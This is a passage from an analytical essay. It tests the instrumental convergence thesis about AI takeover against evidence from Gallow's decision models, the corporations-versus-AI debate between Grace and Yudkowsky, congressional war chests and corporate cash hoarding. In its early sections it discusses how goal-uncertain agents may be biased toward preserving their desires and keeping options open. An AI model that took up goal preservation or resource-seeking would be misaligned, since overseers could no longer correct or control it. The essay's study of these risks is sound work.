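where p₁ to pₙ are the chances that the act leads to each of the n worlds. An act that is certain to lead to one world scores 1. An act that is equally likely to lead to any of four worlds scores √(4 × 1/16) = 1/2, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. An act with a wider spread is more likely to be the best one available, and also more likely to be the worst. If Sia can choose one certain act or either of two acts that each scatter over four worlds of their own, it will pick the certain act about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

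Gallow sees no reason to think that acquiring resources generally leaves less to chance. This may be too pessimistic about human institutions, which often keep reserves to make the next year more predictable. But the effect is small, and insurance would achieve the same thing.

Sequences of choices produce two more biases, one of which is toward keeping current desires. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between a and b, or change its desires in a way that will make it choose a. It can then get a with its desires kept, b with its desires kept, or a with its desires changed. If each of these is equally likely to be what it most wants, it will keep its desires two times in three. Gallow finds desire preservation the most plausible item on Bostrom's list, but Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality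 doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

The remaining bias, towards acts that allow more choices later, is the most relevant to hoarding. In Gallow's example, Sia can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. If there are ten prizes, one plan takes the first and the other nine begin by waiting, so Sia will wait on the first day nine times in ten.

Keeping money in the bank is much like waiting for a later prize, so Gallow's result gives some support to the idea that agents with unknown goals will hold on to what they have. It gives much less support to the idea that they will seek more, and Gallow finds no general bias towards acquiring resources.

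A bias towards more choices doesn't always protect the agent either. Gallow imagines that Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death and the same choice again if it survives. More plans start with roulette than with the safe option, so Sia will probably play, even though five rounds would give it about a 60% chance of dying.

Gallow stresses that these are biases only in a weak sense, because an act can be more likely than its rivals and still be unlikely. His conclusion also depends heavily on the assumption that we can't infer how much someone values one world from how much they value another. Someone who likes a world with 1,000 new clinics will probably like a world with 1,001 at least as much. Many real goals can likewise be achieved to a greater or lesser degree, and extra resources tend to help with them. So Gallow gives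 us good reason to doubt that rationality alone leads to hoarding, but people's actual goals might still lead to it.

### Why corporations have not taken over

Grace takes a standard argument that AI will destroy humanity and replaces the AI systems with corporations. In this version, corporations pursue goals, and it is hard to give one exactly the goals we want. A corporation that only maximises revenue may be useful for a while before it gains enough influence to harm society blatantly. Corporations can also do things far beyond the ability of any individual, so power and resources should gradually pass to them. Although corporations cause real problems, we don't generally think they will end humanity. Grace concludes that something is missing from the argument about AI.

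Kuipers (2012) made the comparison between corporations and AI earlier, calling corporations artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. He thought the risk of a robot takeover was very small and wanted people to work out the rights and responsibilities of corporations instead.

Grace anticipates the replies that corporations consist of people who can rein them in, and that they aren't smart or coherent enough. She answers that the argument about AI should then mention these limits and explain why they don't also apply to AI.

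Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, tries to explain this. Corporations are superhuman at tasks many people can share. Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little better than pick its strongest player. Yudkowsky thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than aircraft design, and that corporations are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. Robert Miles similarly argues in the video *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* that a team of specialists has a superhumanly broad range of abilities, but that pooling them doesn't raise any one ability above the human level.

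The people inside a corporation also want different things. An executive may pass up a profit for fear of prosecution. Managers who assassinated a rival's chief executive would run the greatest legal risk, but much of the benefit would go to others. Corporations have to deal with competitors and governments whose staff think as fast as their own, whereas a superintelligent paperclip maker might think much faster, run perfectly cooperative copies of itself and improve its own methods of thought. Yudkowsky finds that corporations follow convergent strategies only some of the time, acting as if they want to survive in some cases and as if their executives are lazy in others.

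This is a good reply to Grace, but if corporations are too incoherent for their restraint to count against the thesis, they may also be too incoherent for their cash hoards to support it. A defender could answer that if even incoherent agents gather resources, coherent ones will gather more. That follows only if incoherence limits acquisition. Where managers pile up cash because shareholders can't stop them, incoherence causes the hoarding, and a more coherent company would hold less cash.

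Another reply to Grace, *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, objects to her choice of example. It argues that the governments of the United States and China are much more powerful than any corporation, so we should expect governments to be the most dangerous human organisations. That is plausible, given that some governments have nuclear weapons. But governments also consist of people, so most of what Yudkowsky says about mixed motives and slow thinking applies to them too.

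### The factual questions that divide the two sides

Evidence could settle parts of this disagreement. Five questions matter most:

1. Are the surpluses precautionary? If they are, they support a limited form of Goal Pursuit and leave fewer useless hoards to explain.

2. Whom do they serve? If they mainly serve directors, convergence is harder to show, because the private aims of directors are probably more alike than the aims of a museum and a shipping line.

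3. Do they stop growing? Critics expect them to. Growth that carries on regardless should worry people who fear unlimited acquisition, even if it comes from goal displacement, which isn't what Bostrom's argument predicts.

4. How far does selection explain them? To rule it out, defenders need cases in which an institution chose to accumulate, and in which we can see why.

5. Do they tell us anything about AI? Defenders have to identify what makes institutions hoard and give a reason to expect the same in AI systems. Critics who take comfort from human restraint have a similar problem, because an AI may not have the values, the rivals or the limits that restrain people.

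## Campaign war chests before and after the last election

Members of the US Congress may carry unspent campaign money from one election into the next, and political scientists call this money a war chest. Members have to report their balances to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which regulates campaign money, so anyone can check whether a balance falls when its holder has less need for it. Until a member's last race, a war chest might pay for a campaign against a strong opponent. After that race, a member who wanted the money only for that purpose has no reason to keep it.

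### Saving for an unknown opponent

Goodliffe (2004), in *War Chests as Precautionary Savings*, presents a model of an incumbent who faces two elections. Its purpose is to find out whether she would save even if her savings frightened nobody, so it assumes that her money has no effect on who runs against her. Events happen in this order:

1. The incumbent raises money without knowing who her challenger will be.
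2. A challenger enters, and she learns how strong the challenger is.
3. She decides how much to spend, and then wins or loses.
4. If she wins, she takes any leftover money into the second election and again raises money before she knows her opponent.
5. She learns who the second challenger is and spends everything, because the model has no third election to save for.

Each extra dollar is harder to raise than the last. Spending improves her chance of winning, though by less and less, and it helps more against a strong challenger than against a weak one. She chooses the amounts that make this as large as possible:

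−C(r₁) + E[W(s₁, q₁) × (1 − C(r₂) + W(s₂, q₂))]

Here r is the money the incumbent raises, s is the money she spends and q is the quality of the challenger, with 1 and 2 marking the two elections. C is her cost of raising money, W is her chance of winning, and E is the average over the challengers she might meet. Winning an election is worth 1. The first W multiplies every term for the second election because an incumbent who loses the first doesn't run again. Her savings are therefore useless if she loses, so she has a reason to spend everything when the challenger is dangerous.

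Suppose an incumbent would want $600,000 to run against a strong challenger and $200,000 to run against a weak one, and thinks each equally likely. She might raise $400,000. If the challenger turns out to be strong, she spends it all and wishes she had more. If the challenger is weak, spending the last part of it would hardly improve her chances, so she might spend $250,000 and keep $150,000. In this model, money left over after an election shows only that the challenger was weak.

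A candidate can keep the money she doesn't spend, so raising too much is a smaller mistake than raising too little. A law against carrying money over to the next election would remove that advantage and make campaign funds more like a government budget that expires at year end. Missouri's voters passed such a law, but a federal appeals court struck it down.

### How incumbents saved between 1982 and 1998

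Goodliffe tested the model on 3,353 races for the US House of Representatives between 1982 and 1998, involving 890 incumbents. A strong challenger was one who had held elected office. The war chest was the cash an incumbent had left on 31 December of the election year, in 1998 dollars. Incumbents kept an average of $102,000 after facing a strong challenger, $188,000 after facing a weak one, and $250,000 after running unopposed.

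These averages could mislead, because popular incumbents may both attract weak challengers and raise money easily. Goodliffe therefore used fixed effects, a method that compares the same incumbent across years, so that lasting traits such as charisma can't produce the result. The estimates also allow for factors such as scandals, hard primaries and changes to district boundaries. An incumbent with the median war chest of $106,000 after facing a weak challenger would have kept about $70,000 after facing a strong one and $145,000 after running unopposed.

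The pattern fits the model, but it also fits many others. Any politician who spends more on a hard race has less left afterward, even one who saves out of habit and has never thought about the next election. Evidence of precaution would have to show that incumbents prepare for electoral threats before they arise.

Goodliffe found that an incumbent who met a strong challenger in one election out of four raised about $64,000 more per election than one who met only weak challengers, compared with a median of $518,000. The measure of danger is rough because it averages the challengers in a district over about a decade, including races that hadn't happened yet. But an earlier study by Peverill Squire, which Goodliffe cites, similarly found that senators raised about $29,000 more for each additional member of the other party who held a statewide office or a House seat in their state and might run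 against them.

Safe seats fit the precautionary account less well. Goodliffe expected incumbents in districts that leaned towards the other party to save more, since they had more to fear. The estimate was that they saved less, though it was too imprecise to rule out no difference. Goodliffe attributes this to interest groups seeking access, which give safe incumbents more money than they need. If so, some war chests grow because donors want access, and the incumbents only have to accept the money.

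Incumbents with larger war chests also did not cut back much on fundraising, although the model predicts that they will. Once Goodliffe controlled for spending in the previous election, an incumbent who had saved an extra $119,000 raised only about $1,000 less for the next one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Without that control, the effect was larger and statistically significant, but in some other versions of the analysis, incumbents with larger war chests raised more. Goodliffe calls this moderate support for the prediction, but the evidence seems weaker than that.

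However, incumbents spent most of what they raised. An incumbent who raised an extra $233,000 spent about $193,000 of it, even against the same kind of challenger. Median campaign spending was $451,000, and the median war chest was less than a quarter of that. A reserve that small is hard to call a hoard, so the typical war chest supports Goal Pursuit only in its modest form.

### Targets, higher office and retirement

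Ansolabehere and Snyder (2000), in *Campaign War Chests in Congressional Elections*, studied House elections from 1978 to 1998 and found that incumbents act as if they have finite, "target" levels of savings. That would make them like Carroll and Kimball's impatient households. But a target is hard to reconcile with the tiny effect of savings on fundraising, unless incumbents who reach it keep raising money and spend more. Goodliffe, however, found that war chests grow more slowly the longer a member has served, as they would if members were approaching a target.

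The two studies also seem to disagree about insurance, but they agree about when money is left over. Goodliffe reports that Ansolabehere and Snyder considered four motives for saving besides deterrence: retirement income, accidents, insurance and ambition. They found support for all of them except insurance. But what they call an "accident" is a race that turned out easier than expected and left money over, which is exactly how a war chest arises in Goodliffe's model. It is still unclear whether incumbents raised the money because they feared a harder race. The evidence that they did is the rough $64,000 estimate and Squire's work on the Senate.

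Fear of a challenger explains the biggest war chests less well than it explains smaller ones. Ansolabehere and Snyder found considerable evidence that House members built many of the biggest ones to run for higher office, such as the Senate. Those campaigns cost much more, so the money isn't surplus, even though it looks enormous compared with the cost of holding a House seat.

A representative elected before 1980 who retired by 1992 could keep any leftover campaign funds as private wealth. The present ban on personal use, which also covers former members, dates from 1989, according to Bloomberg Government's *Zombie Campaigns-to-Be Hold Millions in Cash With Murky Rules*. Ansolabehere and Snyder conclude that some of the savings before 1992 appear to have been for retirement. Tim Groseclose and Keith Krehbiel, whom Goodliffe quotes, called these "golden parachutes" the main cause of retirements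 from the Congress that ended in January 1993, though Goodliffe also cites a study that suggests otherwise.

The rule helps test private motives because campaign money bought the same advertising for every member, but only some could keep it for personal use. If members saved mainly to enrich themselves, those who could keep the money should have saved far more. In Goodliffe's estimates, they saved about $12,000 more, a difference that is again indistinguishable from zero. The chance of personal gain may have affected when members retired and may explain a few large balances, but it does not seem to have driven saving in general.

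### Whether a war chest keeps challengers away

Journalists often assume that incumbents save money to scare off opponents. If they are right, a war chest can work without being spent, just as the hiders in OpenAI's experiment benefited from locking a ramp away from the seekers without using it themselves. The money would then be useful even in years when the incumbent has no opponent.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1980s about whether war chests deter challengers. Goodliffe lists five studies that found a deterrent effect and seven that found no effect or a negligible one, with Ansolabehere and Snyder among the seven. A prominent study on the other side, by Janet Box-Steffensmeier (1996), measured how long challengers took to enter a race and found that war chests delay them. Goodliffe remarks that some scholars have misread this result, since a delay is not the same as staying out.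 But a challenger who hasn't entered by the primary no longer can, so a long enough delay does keep challengers out.

Part of the difficulty is that money and challengers affect each other. A large war chest at the start of a race may keep strong challengers out (the deterrence theory), and a weak challenger leaves the incumbent with a large war chest at the end (the savings theory). Goodliffe couldn't find a way to test both theories at once and so tested only the savings theory.

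Alfonse D'Amato's re-election suggests another difficulty. D'Amato won a Senate seat from New York in 1980 with 45% of the vote, after a third candidate took votes from his Democratic opponent, Elizabeth Holtzman. She lost by about 88,000 votes and planned to run against him again in 1986. By then he had raised more than $4 million, and an aide said this was a large part of why she decided not to run. The Democrats nominated a weaker candidate. D'Amato had more early money than any other incumbent, even though many of them held much safer seats.

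In Goodliffe's (2005) model, from *When Do War Chests Deter?*, the most popular incumbents don't need a war chest to keep out challengers with good jobs to lose, because such people won't run against them anyway. Among the incumbents who do deter strong challengers, the weakest need the most money. A researcher who looks for a straight-line relation between money and challengers could therefore miss a real effect, because small war chests belong both to incumbents who are too strong to need one and to others who can't deter anybody.

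*War Chests for Deterrence and Savings* (Goodliffe 2007) combines the two motives, deterrence and saving, in one model. Incumbents of moderate strength raise enough to deter a strong challenger and, once they have deterred one, save much of the money for the next election. Stronger incumbents have less reason to save. Saving can therefore mask the deterrent effect.

These models explain how researchers could have overlooked deterrence, but they aren't evidence that it happens. They are also hard to refute, because they predict that the effect will be hard to detect. The D'Amato story comes from only one aide. War chests probably do deter some challengers to vulnerable incumbents, but an easy race and a cautious fundraiser are enough to explain the typical war chest.

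### Money that stays after the last race

Mitch McConnell, a senator from Kentucky and former Republican leader in the Senate, won his last election in November 2020. In February 2025 he announced that he wouldn't run again, and he leaves office in January 2027. The balances below are for 30 June of each year. They come from ProPublica's *Mcconnell Senate Committee JUL QUARTERLY Filings* up to 2024, ProPublica's *Mcconnell Senate Committee* for 2025, and the McConnell Senate Committee's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026).

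| Year | Cash in hand |
|---|---|
| 2019 | $7.9 million |
| 2020 | $16.7 million |
| 2021 | $6.9 million |
| 2022 | $7.6 million |
| 2023 | $8.0 million |
| 2024 | $8.1 million |
| 2025 | $7.3 million |
| 2026 | $7.3 million |

Until 2025, McConnell's fund appears to fit Goodliffe's model. He built up money for a contested race, spent most of it and then saved slowly while he might still have run in 2026. The fund shrank a little after he announced his retirement. Refunds to donors of about $787,000 between April and June 2025 account for most of that year's fall (McConnell Senate Committee, 2025). The fund then stopped shrinking. Between April and June 2026, the campaign received no contributions, but the fund still grew because it earned $43,222 in interest and the campaign spent $34,702, including $14,129 in income tax.

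The fund held nearly $7.4 million when McConnell returned to the Senate in September 2026, according to Raw Story's *McConnell refusing to share millions in campaign cash with desperate colleagues* (2026), citing a report by the Washington Sun. By mid-October, less than three weeks before elections in which Republicans risked losing both chambers, he had given none of it to a party committee or another candidate. McConnell could no longer be saving for a race of his own. If he wanted the money to help his party, the best time to spend it was nearly over. He may have planned to give it later, or he may not have decided yet, as he had been away from the Senate for three months after a fall and pneumonia.

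Whether the money is surplus depends on what he gives up by keeping it. He can't legally spend it on himself, and the interest covers the expenses. A retired politician with no strong wish to help anybody else's campaign gives up almost nothing, so even a small chance of using the money later makes it worth keeping. One who cares a lot about the party gives up whatever $7.4 million could have done in a close election.

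Others have held money for much longer, and some of it turned out to have a use. Associated Press' *What some ex-lawmakers are doing with leftover cash* (2015) listed Evan Bayh, a Democrat who had left the Senate in 2011 and still had $10 million, and Joseph Kennedy II, who had left the House in 1999 and still had $2 million. Bayh ran for the Senate again in 2016 and lost. Bloomberg Government reports that Kennedy's account gave $2 million in 2020 to a political committee supporting his son's Senate campaign. In 2015, both funds would have looked unneeded. Michele Bachmann's campaign money has not found a similar use. Her campaign held $1.7 million in 2015 and still had more than $1.6 million years later, according to News From The States' *Politicians quit Congress, but their ‘zombie’ campaigns stagger on*.

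The most quoted total comes from Roll Call's *Not couch cushion money*, which counted nearly $54 million in 2023 in the accounts of people who had served in the previous Congress and left. This is weaker evidence of hoarding than it sounds, because the balances date from 31 December 2022, a few days before many of these people left office, when they had had little time to dispose of the money. Departing members had also refunded about $15 million over the previous two years. Michael Toner, a former FEC chairman, told Roll Call that the money was "like an insurance policy" for anyone who might run again. That explanation is plausible for Stephanie Murphy, who left the House at 44 with $1.3 million. It is less plausible for Bill Lockyer, an 81-year-old Californian with more than $1 million in a state campaign account, though KQED reports that he too is thinking about a comeback.

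### How leftover money buys influence

Federal law bans personal use of campaign money. Retired members of Congress can return it to donors or give it to charities, universities or the US Treasury. They can also give unlimited amounts to national party committees and up to $2,000 to each candidate's campaign. They have no deadline for disposing of the money. Members can also run leadership PACs, which are funds for supporting colleagues and have looser rules on personal spending.

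A bill summary from Senator Bennet's office (2024) describes how leftover campaign money can become influence. A congressman loses his seat with $5 million left in his account, and a bank hires him as a lobbyist. He then gives the leftover money to politicians who oversee banking. The gifts give them a reason to take his calls and the bank a reason to keep paying him, but cost neither him nor the bank anything. Money that donors gave to win an election now supports his lobbying career. To prevent this, the bill would require him to empty the account before registering as a lobbyist.

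Henry Bonilla, a former Republican congressman from Texas, gave away about $60,000 after leaving office and agreed that some of it was "absolutely" helpful in his lobbying career. He was speaking to reporters for *Zombie Campaigns*, a 2018 Tampa Bay Times investigation with the television station WTSP, which found 51 former candidates who had gone into lobbying and whose old campaigns had given almost $4.5 million to politicians and causes. Campaign Legal Center's *Losers in expensive Senate contests still have plenty of cash* mentions former members of Congress who gave to the lawmakers they were lobbying for foreign clients. These cases don't show how much the gifts achieved, because we don't know what the recipients would have done without them.

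Retiring politicians can use leftover campaign money to keep influence without lobbying. Richard Shelby, a Republican senator from Alabama, had more than $16 million in two accounts in mid-2021, which Bloomberg Government calls the most that any retiring member of Congress had ever held. Lobbyists and companies with business before Congress had given to him even though he had faced little opposition, and corporate PACs kept giving to his leadership PAC after he announced his retirement. Roll Call reports that he had $6.1 million left at the end of 2022, after large gifts to Georgetown University, where his wife had worked, and to groups backing his former chief of staff, who won his seat.

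Shelby, Kennedy and Bonilla are better evidence for instrumental convergence than a large group of incumbents who all want to be re-elected. They raised money in the same way and for the same purpose, but when that purpose ended, the money helped Shelby with a successor, Kennedy with his son and Bonilla with a new job. This fits the idea that money is useful for almost any goal. It doesn't show that they raised the money with those uses in mind. Shelby, at least, seems to have had so much largely because of his donors.

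### Telling inertia, influence and private benefit apart

Robin Tallon, a Democrat from South Carolina, left the House in 1993 with more than $400,000 in his campaign account. He invested the money, and it grew to $1 million. The Tampa Bay Times found that from 2005, while Tallon worked as a lobbyist, the campaign paid him more than $31,000 in unexplained reimbursements, paid his son $20,000 and gave $69,000 to political causes. One gift went to the political fund of a tobacco company that his firm represented. Tallon said he had always considered running again. After 25 years he told a reporter, "I need to give that money away at this point." The account was still open two months later.

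Every explanation fits this one account. The former candidate might have been keeping open the option of another campaign, helping his clients, paying his family or putting off a tedious job, or doing all four at different times. Asking him doesn't settle it, because a possible comeback is the most respectable reason to give, and most of the former candidates the reporters confronted gave it.

Some explanations for keeping campaign money, such as plans to run again or lobby, can't apply to politicians who have died. The Tampa Bay Times found eight campaigns that kept spending after the candidate's death. Mark Takai, a congressman from Hawaii, died in July 2016, and over the next 17 months his campaign paid more than $100,000 to a consulting firm owned by its treasurer. A statement on behalf of Takai's family said the family had authorised the payments and that the treasurer was helping to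 close the campaign and set up a foundation. Takai's own goals can't explain why the account stayed open. The delay looks more like an agency problem or the slow winding-up of an estate. Other accounts close quickly. When Don Young of Alaska died in office in 2022, his campaign gave large sums to an institute named after him and had nothing left by the end of the year.

The investigation doesn't show how common each motive is, because of how the reporters chose their cases. They ranked campaigns by how many payments each had made after its final election, examined more than 350 by hand and dropped those with few payments, leaving about 100, which had spent more than $20 million since 1995. This method would probably miss accounts left untouched for twenty years, as well as the campaigns of Joe Lieberman and Charlie Norwood, which gave more than 90% of their money to charity and closed within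 a year. Because it selects campaigns that kept spending leftover money, it overstates how common private benefit is and understates inertia. The reporters also included about 20 of the campaigns mainly because the former candidate had become a lobbyist, which inflates the share of lobbyists.

A better study would follow the campaign account of everyone who left Congress in a given period until the account closed or its owner ran again. The FEC's records already contain most of the data this would need. If former members keep the money in case they run again, younger ones should keep more of it, and they should give it away when running again becomes impossible, for example because of serious illness. If they keep it for influence, their gifts should increase when they start lobbying and should go to the committees that matter to their clients, which could be checked against lobbying records.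 If they keep it for private benefit, they should pay relatives or their own firms more than the usual price for the work. Such payments should also be less common when enforcement is stricter, but enforcement has recently been weak. In October 2026 the FEC had only two members and couldn't enforce the law, according to CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day* (2026).

Inertia is the hardest to detect because it involves no action. The FEC may have accidentally provided a test by writing several times to dormant campaigns, including a batch of 50 described in Bloomberg Government's *Attacking the Undead*, to ask whether they intended to shut down. A letter doesn't change what the money could buy, so if campaigns that received one closed much more often than similar campaigns that didn't, many of them had probably stayed open through neglect. But the letter also implies a possible fine, which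 might frighten somebody who had been living off the account into closing it, so researchers would need to look separately at the campaigns that had spent almost nothing before the letter came.

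## Corporate cash as insurance, tax planning and managerial advantage

A company's cash is harder to interpret than a retired senator's leftover campaign money. The senator can decide alone what to do with his money, but shareholders own the company while managers choose whether to keep its cash, spend it or pay it out. The cash could protect shareholders against a bad year or make life comfortable for managers. Anyone using it as evidence about what goal-directed agents do first has to ask whose goals it serves.

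US companies outside finance held close to $4 trillion in cash and easily sold securities, according to *Understanding the Rise in Corporate Cash* (Faulkender, Hankins and Petersen, 2018). Companies need some of this for everyday payments, but better payment systems should have reduced that need over time. Most of the debate is about whether the rest is insurance, a way of putting off tax, or a benefit to managers.

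### Insurance, tax and Jensen's theory

Suppose a drug company has a promising treatment in trials when sales of its main product collapse. If it has enough cash, it can finish the trials without selling shares at a low price or borrowing from lenders who know it is in trouble. Keeping cash for this reason is called precautionary saving. The cash also has option value, because the company can use it to invest quickly when a good opportunity comes up.

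If companies hold cash as insurance, those that find it hard to raise money should save the most. Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2006), in *Why Do U.S. Firms Hold So Much More Cash*, cite a study by Almeida, Campello and Weisbach, which found that companies with poor access to finance saved part of the cash they generated, while companies with good access did not.

The tax explanation applies to multinationals. Until 2018, the United States taxed the foreign profits of American companies only when they brought those profits home. If a subsidiary earned $100 in a country with a 10% tax when the US rate was 35%, the company could keep $90 abroad, or pay the difference between the two rates and have $65 at home. Waiting made sense if the company had no urgent use for the money in the United States and hoped for a lower rate. That hope was reasonable because Congress had temporarily allowed a lower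 rate in the mid-2000s.

Cash of this kind may sit idle for years without exceeding what the company needs. Moving it to somebody who could use it would cost more than a quarter of it, so shareholders might agree with managers that it should stay where it is.

In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers* (1986), the economist Michael Jensen argued that managers and shareholders often disagree about what to do with free cash flow, the money left over once a company has funded every project likely to earn more than its cost of capital. Shareholders would do better to take this money and invest it elsewhere. But managers would rather keep it and expand, because they gain power by controlling more resources and their pay tends to rise as the company grows.

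Jensen's main example was the American oil industry. After oil prices rose in 1973, the companies had far more cash than they could spend well on exploration. They kept exploring anyway, and they bought businesses they knew little about, as when Mobil bought the owner of the Montgomery Ward department stores. Jensen thought companies should take on more debt, because managers who have to pay interest can't hold on to the cash.

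Jensen's explanation is the closest of the three to instrumental convergence, except that the agents are managers, not companies. Managers gain power from resources whatever they plan to do with them. But many managers may just enjoy running something big, in which case size is a final goal.

### How economists estimate normal cash

A large company will usually have more cash than a small one, so economists compare each company's cash with what similar companies hold. Tim Opler and three colleagues published an influential model for doing this in 1999. Bates and colleagues added some variables and estimated it with data from the 1980s. These are some of its main terms:

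predicted cash ratio = 0.31 + 0.23 × risk − 0.23 × working capital − 0.36 × capital spending − 0.37 × debt + 0.04 × research + other terms

The cash ratio is cash and marketable securities divided by total assets. Risk is how much cash flow varies from year to year in the company's industry. Working capital here excludes cash and is mostly inventories and money that customers owe, minus short-term debts. The formula divides research spending by sales and everything else by total assets. The other terms include size, dividends, acquisitions and money the company has just raised.

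The average risk measure rose from about 7% in the 1980s to about 16% in 2004. Multiplying that increase of about 9 percentage points by 0.23 suggests that higher risk alone would lead a company to hold about 2 percentage points more of its assets in cash.

If the model predicts that a company will hold 15% of its assets in cash and it holds 23%, economists call the difference, 8% of its assets, "excess" cash. The name is a bit misleading, because the figure measures how much more the company holds than similar companies usually do, not how much it could do without. If every company kept twice as much cash as it needed, the model would predict those higher levels, because the differences between actual and predicted cash average out to zero across the companies used to estimate it.

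A company can also have excess cash for a harmless reason that the model leaves out. Bates and colleagues found that their model underestimated cash by about 8% of assets at companies that had gone public within the past five years. Many of these companies had probably sold shares and not yet spent the proceeds.

The model can also miss hoarding. If managers of research-heavy companies hoard more than others because outsiders can't judge whether their projects need the money, the model would count that hoarding as a normal effect of research. Excess cash is therefore a poor measure of surplus, but it is a good way to find unusual companies and see what they do next.

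Opler and colleagues found that operating losses were the main reason for large changes in companies' excess cash. They found little evidence that excess cash quickly led to more investment, acquisitions or payments to shareholders. This is roughly what we would expect if companies were keeping the money for bad years.

### Why the average cash ratio more than doubled

Bates, Kahle and Stulz (2009) report that the average cash ratio of US industrial companies more than doubled between 1980 and 2006. By the end of this period, the average company could have repaid all its debts with its cash. An earlier version of the study, with data through 2004, gives a ratio of 10.5% in 1980 and 24.0% in the final year.

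This is surprising because companies were getting better at managing with less cash. They could forecast their needs more accurately and use new financial contracts to hedge against more kinds of risk.

Bates and colleagues conclude that companies needed more cash because their cash flows became much riskier, they did more research, and they held less inventory. Inventories fell from about 20% of assets in the 1980s to about 12% in the early 2000s. A manufacturer that keeps fewer parts in stock may need cash to buy them in a hurry, so part of the increase in cash was one kind of reserve replacing another. In the 2006 version of the paper, the fall in working capital contributed more to the predicted increase than the rise in risk did.

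They then used the model from the 1980s to predict how much cash companies would hold later. If managers had become more inclined to hoard, companies should have held more than the model predicted. In 2004 average holdings were within about half a percentage point of the prediction, and in the early 1990s companies had held less than predicted. In the published version, they report "no consistent evidence" that agency conflicts contributed to the increase.

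Jensen's theory is also a poor fit for the companies that accumulated the most cash. It is about mature businesses with more money than good ways to invest it, but many of these companies were young and had good reason to worry about running out. Among companies that paid no dividends, the median cash ratio rose from 6.0% in 1980 to 19.4% in 2004. Among companies that paid dividends, the average ratio showed no upward trend. The rise was especially steep among companies that were losing money.

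However, the study tests whether hoarding got worse, not whether it already existed. If managers in the 1980s already kept too much cash, a model based on their behaviour would include the same excess. Many young, risky companies also joined the stock market, which could explain part of the rise in the average even if no company had decided to save more. But the average also more than doubled among companies that had not listed recently.

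The evidence on risk is also weaker than the evidence from East Germany, because a company largely chooses how risky to be. Still, the results favour insurance as the explanation for the typical company's cash.

### Money abroad before and after 2018

Typical companies don't hold most of the cash, though. Faulkender and colleagues used confidential data from a mandatory US government survey of multinationals, which records each foreign subsidiary's cash. They found that the build-up of cash was concentrated in these subsidiaries. The usual precautionary reasons explained cash held in the United States but not the growing amounts abroad. The researchers attribute that growth to falling foreign tax rates and looser rules on shifting income between countries.

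Bates and colleagues had found the reverse pattern, with a larger increase among companies with no foreign taxable income. Both results may be right, because an average of cash ratios gives a small biotechnology company the same weight as Microsoft, while a few very large companies can account for much of the total in dollars. Insurance could therefore explain most companies' behaviour even if tax explains a large part of the $4 trillion.

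They also interpret research spending differently. Companies that do a lot of research hold a lot of cash, and Bates and colleagues take this as a sign of precaution, since such companies would lose valuable projects if their money ran out. Faulkender and colleagues point out that patents and other intellectual property also make it easier to shift profits to low-tax countries. The location of the cash helps distinguish the two explanations, and companies with intellectual property had the largest accumulations in their foreign subsidiaries.

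The US tax law of December 2017 provided a better test. It largely ended the tax on bringing foreign profits home and imposed a one-off tax on past foreign profits wherever companies kept them, so waiting no longer saved any money. Federal Reserve economists Smolyansky, Suarez and Tabova estimated in *U.S. Corporations' Repatriation of Offshore Profits* (2019) that companies brought home $777 billion in 2018, or about 78% of their offshore cash. Share buybacks, in which a company buys its own shares from investors, rose sharply, but any effect on investment was harder to see.

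The cost of moving these companies' money had changed within a few months while the dangers they faced had stayed much the same, which is strong evidence that tax was the reason so much of the money stayed abroad. The buybacks also count against the idea that companies needed all of it as insurance, and a manager determined to keep cash would not have handed it to shareholders. The evidence on buybacks is weaker than the evidence on location, because the same law cut the main corporate tax rate from 35% to 21%, which gave companies more money to pay out anyway.

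Cash kept abroad for tax reasons is instrumental in much the same way as the tax returns in Bostrom's example, since nobody wants it there for its own sake. But many companies kept cash abroad because they all faced the same American rule, and most of the money moved when the rule changed. Their behavior is therefore very weak evidence of what agents with different aims would do in other circumstances.

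### Why managers may waste cash without hoarding it

Jarrad Harford tested Jensen's theory in *Corporate Cash Reserves and Acquisitions* (1999), using a model of normal cash holdings to identify companies with unusually large reserves. These companies made more takeover attempts, and their targets were more often in unrelated industries. When they bid, they lost about seven cents of market value for every dollar of excess cash they held. The performance of the combined businesses then fell by more than one would otherwise expect.

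A company with $1 billion of excess cash would lose about $70 million in this way, which is serious but leaves most of the billion intact. Some of the fall in value might reflect what investors learned from the bid, for instance that the company had run out of better ideas. The pattern also has exceptions, as Gao and Mohamed argue in *Cash-rich acquirers do not always make bad acquisitions* (2018).

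In *Corporate Governance and the Value of Cash Holdings* (2007), Amy Dittmar and Jan Mahrt-Smith estimated how much an extra dollar of cash adds to a company's market value, depending on whether shareholders can control the managers. In badly governed companies, where shareholders can't, investors valued the extra dollar at only 42 to 88 cents. Good governance roughly doubled its value. Badly governed companies also spent their excess cash quickly, in ways that reduced their later operating performance.

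Investors can expect managers to waste cash even though agency problems don't explain why companies hold more of it, because managers can waste cash by spending it. Suppose two companies each have 100 in cash and no good use for it. One pays it to shareholders. The other spends it on a rival worth only 70, because its chief executive wants to run a bigger company. Both end the year with no spare cash, so a researcher who looked only at their cash balances would see no difference between them.

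The worst managers may hold the least cash, because cash is what remains after they have spent what they want to spend. Harford, Mansi and Maxwell found in *Corporate governance and firm cash holdings in the US* (2008) that American companies with weaker governance held smaller reserves. Managers in the United States may have good reason to spend the money, since a large reserve can attract a hostile buyer or a shareholder who demands a dividend, and using it to buy another company puts it out of reach of both.

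Comparisons between countries suggest the opposite. Bates and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Dittmar, Mahrt-Smith and Servaes suggesting that companies hold more cash in countries with greater agency problems. Perhaps managers there can hoard cash safely because nobody can take it from them. If so, bad governance could lead to either hoarding or waste, depending on how secure managers feel.

This matters for the comparison with instrumental convergence because cash is only one kind of resource. A chief executive who spends $5 billion in cash on a company with 20,000 employees is still pursuing resources. If Jensen is right, the clearest evidence of acquisitive managers will be the size of what they control, including any spare staff they keep, and measuring only idle cash will miss most of that evidence.

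### Berkshire Hathaway's cash

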